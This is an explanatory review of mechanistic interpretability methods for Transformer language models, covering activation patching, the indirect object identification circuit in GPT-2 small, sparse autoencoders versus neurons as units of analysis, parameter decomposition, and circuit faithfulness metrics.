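# Limits of interpretability methods for large Transformer models, and the open research directions

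## What a Transformer computes and how researchers examine it

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, examines the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers need interpretability because nobody writes down the method a network uses. Developers design a training procedure, and training then sets the network's parameters, often billions of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making process as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

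Interpretability research is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces its modern form to studies around 2014 that visualized what the layers of image-recognition networks respond to. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers catalogued what information they could read from a network's layers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed describing networks as circuits of interpretable features. Most research since then has studied the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models.

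### From text to a prediction

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). In the next step, called the embedding, the model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the early research examined, also adds a vector for the token's position in the text.

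From here on, every token position carries one running vector, the residual stream. A Transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron), and GPT-2 small has 12 of each. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes an update and adds it back. After two pairs of layers the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

h₂ = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

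Here h₀ is the embedding and each other term is what one layer added. Like most of this literature, the formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and a layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. The sum also lets researchers ask how much each component contributed to the result.

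An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and the layer adds their outputs together. Each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, using four learned matrices. One matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and another turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The dot product of the query and a key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, is a score for how well the two match. A softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that sum to one. For example, if a head at the final "to" gave "Mary" a score of 2 and "John" a score of 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, ignoring other words.

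The third matrix turns the vector at each position into a value. The head averages these values using the attention weights, and the fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back into the residual stream at "to". Queries and keys thus determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can study the two separately. If a researcher records a head's attention weights in one run and holds them fixed, the rest of the head is a linear map.

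An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies a nonlinear function, which in the original Transformer replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result, called its activation, and adds it to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers transform features and retrieve facts.

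After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Only the probabilities at the last position are needed to continue the text. Software uses them to choose a token, appends it, and runs the model again to get the next one.

Researchers often track the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.56 means that the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why this measure suits a Transformer. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so, normalisation aside, the logit difference is the sum of the components' contributions. A component's effect on the probability, however,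 depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

### Features, circuits and causal effects

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents internally, such as whether a name has already appeared in the text. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of vectors that a given point in the network can produce. They then measure how strongly the feature is present by projecting the current vector onto that direction.

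The basic tool for finding a feature is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a human-supplied label from a layer's activations. A researcher could collect residual-stream vectors at the names in thousands of sentences, label each by whether the name is a repeat, and train a linear classifier on most of them. If the classifier labels the remaining vectors correctly, the information is present at that layer and can be recovered linearly. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. The logit lens needs no labels. It applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer's activations as though that layer were the last. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer 20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is closest to "France", with "Paris" third.

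A probe can find only what its maker thought to label. The sparse autoencoder approaches the problem from the other end, with no labels at all. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few learned features:

z = σ(W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂z, with training to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder, on the left, computes a list z of feature strengths that is several times longer than h (σ is a nonlinear function). The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W₂, and adds the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes two penalties. The first grows with the reconstruction error, and the second grows with the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually also fix the length of each direction, because training could otherwise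 lower the second penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. People or other language models then name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Researchers make z longer than h because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

Features describe single places in a network. To describe how these places work together, researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are its heads and MLP layers. Each component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so every component in an earlier layer has an edge to it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this graph for GPT-2 small with about 32,500 edges. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. The nodes can also be finer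 units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Measuring what a node or edge causes requires interfering with the computation. One way is ablation, which replaces a component's signal with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Activation patching makes the replacement more selective, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) still describes it as a central experimental tool of the field. The procedure takes three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

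1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store its activations. The clean prompt here is the sentence about the store, and the right answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in the one respect of interest. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of a single head, with its stored value from the clean run.

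Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching. The patch raises the difference by 2 − (−1) = 3, out of a gap of 4 − (−1) = 5, so it recovers 3/5, or 60%, of the clean behaviour. A score of 0 would mean that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 that patching this one activation restored it fully. Repeating the patched run for each head in turn maps where the relevant information travels.

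Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so the resulting map depends on which pair researchers choose. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that detect the language, and may not affect the parts that recall the fact.

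The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If an output is correct only when components A and B both carry the right signal, restoring A alone won't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run will destroy it. If either component were enough by itself, restoring A alone would restore the answer, and corrupting A alone would leave it intact.

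### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study that later researchers have returned to many times. Wang, Variengien and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small picks the person who receives the object, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object ("Mary") a higher logit than the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

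A model can solve the task with a simple procedure of finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out roughly these steps. They found it by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another chosen component and leaves its other connections unchanged.

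Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, which the researchers called name movers, raised the logit difference directly. From the final "to", they placed on average 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

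The next step back was to ask what directs a name mover to "Mary" when "John" is also available. Path patching into the name movers' queries pointed to four heads in the eighth and ninth layers, which lower the attention that the name movers give to "John". Those heads depend in turn on earlier ones that detect the repetition. The full circuit has seven classes of head:

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
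|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Look back to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Produce a similar signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The final "to" | Pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
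| Name mover heads | The final "to" | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals using sentences in which one of them was misleading, and found that position had the greater effect. Much of the information passed through the circuit therefore identifies a place in the text.

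Two results supported the account. First, when the researchers replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with their averages on sentences containing three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Second, if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors, and it did. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Mentioning the subject again instead caused no such errors.

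GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, and it is now a historical system. But researchers still use the indirect object identification task, which Chen and colleagues call the most widely used task in circuit discovery.

A full explanation of a large model would have to do for all of its behaviour what this circuit attempts for one sentence pattern. It would have to identify units that the network's computation depends on and that people can describe, and correctly predict how changing them changes the output. Barez and colleagues would add that the findings should hold under a new random seed or a paraphrase of the prompt. The standard that Sharkey and colleagues set, prediction even on arbitrary inputs, requires coverage far beyond a set of templates. The explanation would also have to take a manageable amount of human attention and computing.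 Elhage and colleagues rewrote Transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers as tables that show how each token affects the prediction of every other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for one head has about 2.5 billion readable entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind.

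## Neurons, learned features and the choice of unit

The circuit for indirect object identification has 26 parts because Wang and colleagues described it in terms of attention heads. If they had used the individual numbers that those heads output, the list of parts would be far longer. The model's arithmetic does not determine which list is right, because rewriting an activation vector in other coordinates does not change what the model computes. For example, if a layer's two neurons have activations (3, 1), that vector is 3 units of the first neuron plus 1 unit of the second, but it is also 2 units of the direction (1, 1) plus 1 unit of the direction (1, −1). If (1, 1) meant that the text is in French and (1, −1) that it is a question, only the description in directions would explain something.

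Researchers disagree about which units to use when analyzing a large language model. Some work with the model's neurons, others with features that a second network learns, and a few with pieces of the model's parameters.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Results from language models were also discouraging, and Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started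 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero then leaves only the first feature. When two features are active together at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works only if this is rare. If each feature were active on 1% of tokens, independently, a given pair would coincide on one token in 10,000. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, with much less interference between any two. But superposition makes single neurons hard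 to interpret, because one neuron's activation can depend on many features, as the first neuron's does on all three in the small example.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the example of the French question, there are only two features for the two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the coordinates separates the features completely.

The argument from superposition to sparse autoencoders runs as follows:

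1. A model represents the properties it uses as directions in activation space.
2. It represents more of these properties than it has neurons.
3. Only a few properties are active on any one token, so they can share neurons with little interference.
4. Single neurons therefore respond to mixtures of unrelated properties, and anyone who studies them one by one will miss the model's real parts.
5. A second network that rewrites each activation vector with as few directions as possible will recover the directions that the model uses.

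The last step does not follow from the others. A short description of the activations might rely on directions that the model never uses. The claim that properties outnumber neurons is also less certain than it once seemed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has to carry the output of every layer, yet it typically has only a quarter as many dimensions as one MLP layer has neurons, so it needs much more compression. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If that is right, sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream address a real problem, while MLP layers may not need them.

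### What the training objective of a sparse autoencoder rewards

Sparse autoencoders became the standard remedy. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported interpretable features from the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. With feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative, the basic design minimizes the loss

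L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The reconstruction error alone would hardly constrain the features, because many large sets of directions can reproduce h exactly. The penalty on total strength would push every strength to zero if it were the only term. Neither term depends on what later layers do with h.

Some of the method's known defects follow from this formula. Suppose a model represents a single feature at strength s, and the autoencoder has learned exactly the right direction, with length 1. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, even this autoencoder gives a feature of strength 1 a value of 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 a value of zero.

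Feature absorption is a worse problem for anyone who wants to interpret the learned features. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S, another represents the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular. If the autoencoder learns each direction separately, the token "short" needs two strengths of 1, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns a direction for "short" that already includes "starts with S", it can reproduce the same vector with a single strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The combined direction adds no reconstruction error, because "short" always starts with S. Training therefore favours it, and the feature that appears to detect an initial S does not activate on "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) documented this pattern in features for the first letters of words. Someone who names such a feature from its strongest examples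 would not see the exceptions.

Feature splitting also happens because autoencoders are trained to use few active features at a time. With room for more features, an autoencoder replaces a general feature with several specialized ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. Since neither size is the correct one, the number of nodes in a circuit drawn with these features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

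### Instability, unexplained error and random controls

If sparse autoencoders recovered a model's own features, two that differ only in their random starting values (seeds) should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total strength were more stable than newer ones that keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a recognized failure mode of the method, along with splitting, absorption, duplicate features and features that never become active.

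A high interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Transformers with random parameters. An automated pipeline that writes and scores explanations rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random Transformer still gives each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular tokens. The result does not show that features from trained models are meaningless.

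The difference between h and ĥ is also a problem, because the model may use whatever the autoencoder leaves out. Researchers can measure its importance by replacing h with ĥ as the model runs and checking how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which could do more damage. Neel Nanda agreed in substance but replied that the right curve for converting lost accuracy into lost compute is hard to find. These figures describe autoencoders from 2024, but how to treat the remainder is still a problem. When researchers trace circuits through learned features, they commonly add the leftover error as a separate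 node whose meaning is unknown.

### Circuits drawn in neurons

These defects matter more if neurons are a workable alternative, and in 2026 several groups argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and learned features on Llama 3.1 8B, using a subject-verb agreement task. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they took 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, scored how much each unit contributed to the choice of verb, and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then replaced the activations of all other units of the same kind with averages and measured, on 40 new pairs, how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained.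 They also ablated the circuit itself to see whether the preference disappeared.

Two technical choices explain much of why neurons had seemed to be poor units of analysis. One was that earlier comparisons used the output vector of an MLP layer, whose entries are sums over all the neurons in that layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the layer multiplies each by its output vector and sums the results. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages training to align features with neurons, but not with the entries of the output vector.

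The other choice was how to score each unit's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by moving its activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for the given input and needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. Their circuits scored close to perfectly on both tests with about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, and about 100 were enough to control the behaviour. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy, even though the comparison let those circuits include the error term as a node.

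The study shows that neurons can serve as parts of a small circuit, but not that a person can say what each of the 200 neurons does. On a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons with a recognizable role, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. Both tasks are narrow, and subject-verb agreement is among the simplest things a language model does.

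### What individual neurons do

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous in a 2020 paper, but he argues in his essay that the paper's interpretation was wrong. According to the journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, better tools show that the neuron detects V shapes, including pointed fox faces and jets of flame, and that round shapes push its activation the other way. The older tools generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, which introduced traces of whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function.

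For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron as two poles. Many current models, including Llama and Qwen, compute a neuron's activation as a product of two numbers, a gate and a signal:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are learned vectors, h is the incoming vector, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Because the signal can have either sign, the same neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream on some inputs and subtract it on others. These two cases, the neuron's poles, may have different uses. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main use, another 7% have two related uses, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

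Cammarata thinks most of what still looks polysemantic comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each of these is a short step from the last, whereas superposition would group unrelated things because they do not interfere with each other. The distinction matters for how networks learn, but it is less help in interpreting the neuron, because predicting when it will fire still requires knowing all the branches.

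高 reports that Cammarata also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons covered a broader category, rather than the mixture of unrelated features that superposition would predict when neurons are scarce. For instance, one detector of curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is the most direct test of superposition so far, but it concerns a layer that detects simple shapes in an old image network. A language model has to store many unconnected facts, and it would lose them by merging them into broader categories.

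*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, makes a more measurable case for neurons in language models. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero for each token, the language modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

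They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token in the range of strong activations. Inserting these predictions after ablating the neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
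- A model wrote new text to match the description, and the text made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from the least demanding of these tests. Most random text is nothing like the passages on which a neuron fires, so even a vague description can separate the two. The simulation test is stronger because it measures how well the description can replace the neuron inside the model, and about a quarter of the damage remains unrepaired.

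### What neurons write to the residual stream

Most research had described neurons by the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examined their outputs, using the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector inside a model into the tokens it favours. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would be a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of when it activates did not mention John.

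They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers the concern that each layer has its own code. They also found that although researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

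The low rate of mixing does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without ever contributing both at once. The third finding also leaves a practical difficulty, since a fact that depends on many readable neurons still needs a long explanation. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap test neurons on safety tasks, which is relevant to whether interpretability is useful in practice.

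### Objections to the neuron basis

The estimate that 90% of poles have one main job depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Someone who treats the same idiom in two languages as two concepts will get a lower figure than someone who treats it as one. A neuron can also wrongly appear to have unrelated jobs. This happened with a neuron for the Titanic because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. Cammarata replies that the exact percentage matters much less than why things share a neuron. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining jobs by a neuron's connections rather than by how similar the texts are. This is the better answer because researchers can use a classification by connections to predict the effects of interventions, and others can check those predictions.

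Weak activations are harder to dismiss. Cammarata's Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its description becomes vaguer when weaker activations are included. The pruning result suggests that weak activations do nothing, in which case researchers could ignore them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models (those that don't use mixture-of-experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

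| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had to keep. Part of the gap arises because they left their model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before sending them to experts. Whether this holds for the Goodfire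 model is unknown.

Even a 2.9% increase in loss may not be negligible, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in training compute, as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders. Advocates of neurons should also report their pruning results in terms of training compute, the measure on which autoencoders did poorly.

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most valuable where a model behaves unexpectedly, and that ordinary documents contain few such cases. The post proposes testing on nonsense, rare tokens known to produce odd behaviour, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safeguards. The text that agents wrote to activate neurons partly meets this objection, because it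 lay outside the corpus. But the agents wrote it to fit the descriptions, so it could not reveal behaviour that the descriptions omit.

There is also direct evidence for learned features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 481 people. They showed participants the images that most strongly activate a unit and tested whether participants could recognize the common pattern in new images. Participants did consistently better with learned features than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found something similar in AlexNet, a 2012 image network, where neurons explained less than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata would expect neurons to do badly in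 networks that old. Cammarata replaced parts of InceptionV1's design with later improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. So the experiments with people are good evidence about older image networks but weak evidence about current language models, on which nobody appears to have run an equivalent study.

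### Parameters as the unit

Neurons and sparse autoencoder features both describe activations, the numbers that a model computes on a given input, but they don't explain the parameters that produce those activations. According to an August 2026 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, even a perfect set of features would leave the parameters unexplained. The features still communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Calculating the connection strength between each pair of features would therefore reveal many connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour.

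Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Given an input vector x, each piece computes the projection v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the parts add up exactly to the original weights.

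The aim is to use as few pieces as possible on each token. A second network estimates the causal importance of each piece as a number between 0 and 1. If a piece's importance is 0, removing all or part of it on that token should not affect the model's output. Training pushes these numbers down while penalizing any change in the output caused by removing unimportant pieces.

The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is named for how it chooses what to remove. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that always removed everything judged unimportant at once could wrongly classify both as unimportant. Removing only one would expose the mistake. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination that does the most damage. This is a stricter requirement than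 the sparse autoencoder's objective, which doesn't test whether the model depends on a feature. The researchers expect it to prevent feature splitting, and in their experiments the pieces split less than learned features and were about as easy to interpret. They could also edit the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

But the model in these experiments had four layers and 67 million parameters, which makes Qwen3-32B nearly 500 times larger. The importance estimates also come from another neural network, which researchers have to trust. Still, one finding supports the return to neurons. Linsefors, who helped develop the method, notes that it found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons. The method could have found many more mechanisms than neurons if the model had packed them into these layers. This evidence is indirect, since a small model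 may have less to compress than a large one.

### An experiment that would decide between the units

Studies so far have compared neurons with learned features on grammar, or parameter pieces with learned features in a small model. A fair comparison would use one large model and trace circuits for the same behaviours in neurons, learned features and parameter pieces, with random directions as a control. Researchers would write their descriptions from ordinary text. Then, without revising them, they would use only those descriptions to predict how ablating or strengthening chosen units changes the model's logits on the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists.

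The scoring would have to count error terms and weak activations as unexplained, and penalize longer descriptions. Methods that involve training would have to produce similar results from different random seeds, and every method would have to score much worse on a model with random parameters. If neurons predicted the results of the interventions as well as learned features did at the same total description length, there would be little reason to train a second network for MLP layers. If learned features predicted them much better on the unusual text, the one-job estimates for neurons would describe only their most typical behaviour.

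Superposition needs a separate test, and Cammarata's experiment with 10 neurons suggests one. Researchers could train a series of language models that differ only in the number of neurons per MLP layer, on text that includes the same set of invented, unrelated facts. The theory of superposition predicts that the narrower models will keep many of these facts by letting them share neurons, whereas on Cammarata's account they should lose the details and keep broader categories.

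## How circuits are tested for causal faithfulness

After researchers choose their units and identify a candidate circuit, they must show that the model uses it. They usually test this by ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with other values, and comparing the output with the full model's. The replacement values can also affect how the circuit itself behaves, so the resulting faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the choice of values.

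### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for indirect object identification by three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C is intact, M the full model, and C \ K the circuit with a set of nodes K ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K) for every set K of nodes in the circuit. The circuit and the model must also respond alike to damage.
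- **Minimality:** for every node v in the circuit, there is some set K such that ablating v after K changes F a lot.

Suppose a model has two separate chains of heads, A and B, and either can find the right name. The logit difference is 4 if at least one chain works and 0 if neither does.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chains A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
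| Chains A and B plus an idle head | Yes | Yes | No |

A circuit containing only chain A scores 4, the same as the full model. If researchers ablate A in both, the circuit's score falls to 0, but the model still scores 4 because B still works. The example also shows why the minimality test lets researchers remove other nodes before the one being tested. When the circuit contains both chains, ablating one head of A doesn't change the score, because B still works. Once researchers remove B, ablating that head lowers the score from 4 to 0.

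Checking completeness exhaustively is impractical for a circuit of 26 heads, which has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead removed random subsets and whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, and the two stayed close. But when they chose heads one at a time to widen the gap, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness alone would also have been a poor guide, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the circuit they proposed was off by 0.46.

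The logit difference covers only two tokens. To compare the whole output distribution, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define faithfulness as its negative, so that higher is better:

faithfulness(C) = −E_x [ Σ_t p_M(t|x) · ln( p_M(t|x) / p_C(t|x) ) ]

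E_x is the average over prompts x, the sum runs over all tokens t, and p_M and p_C are the probabilities the full model and the circuit give each token. If the model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2 and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score for that prompt is −(0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4)), or about −0.09.

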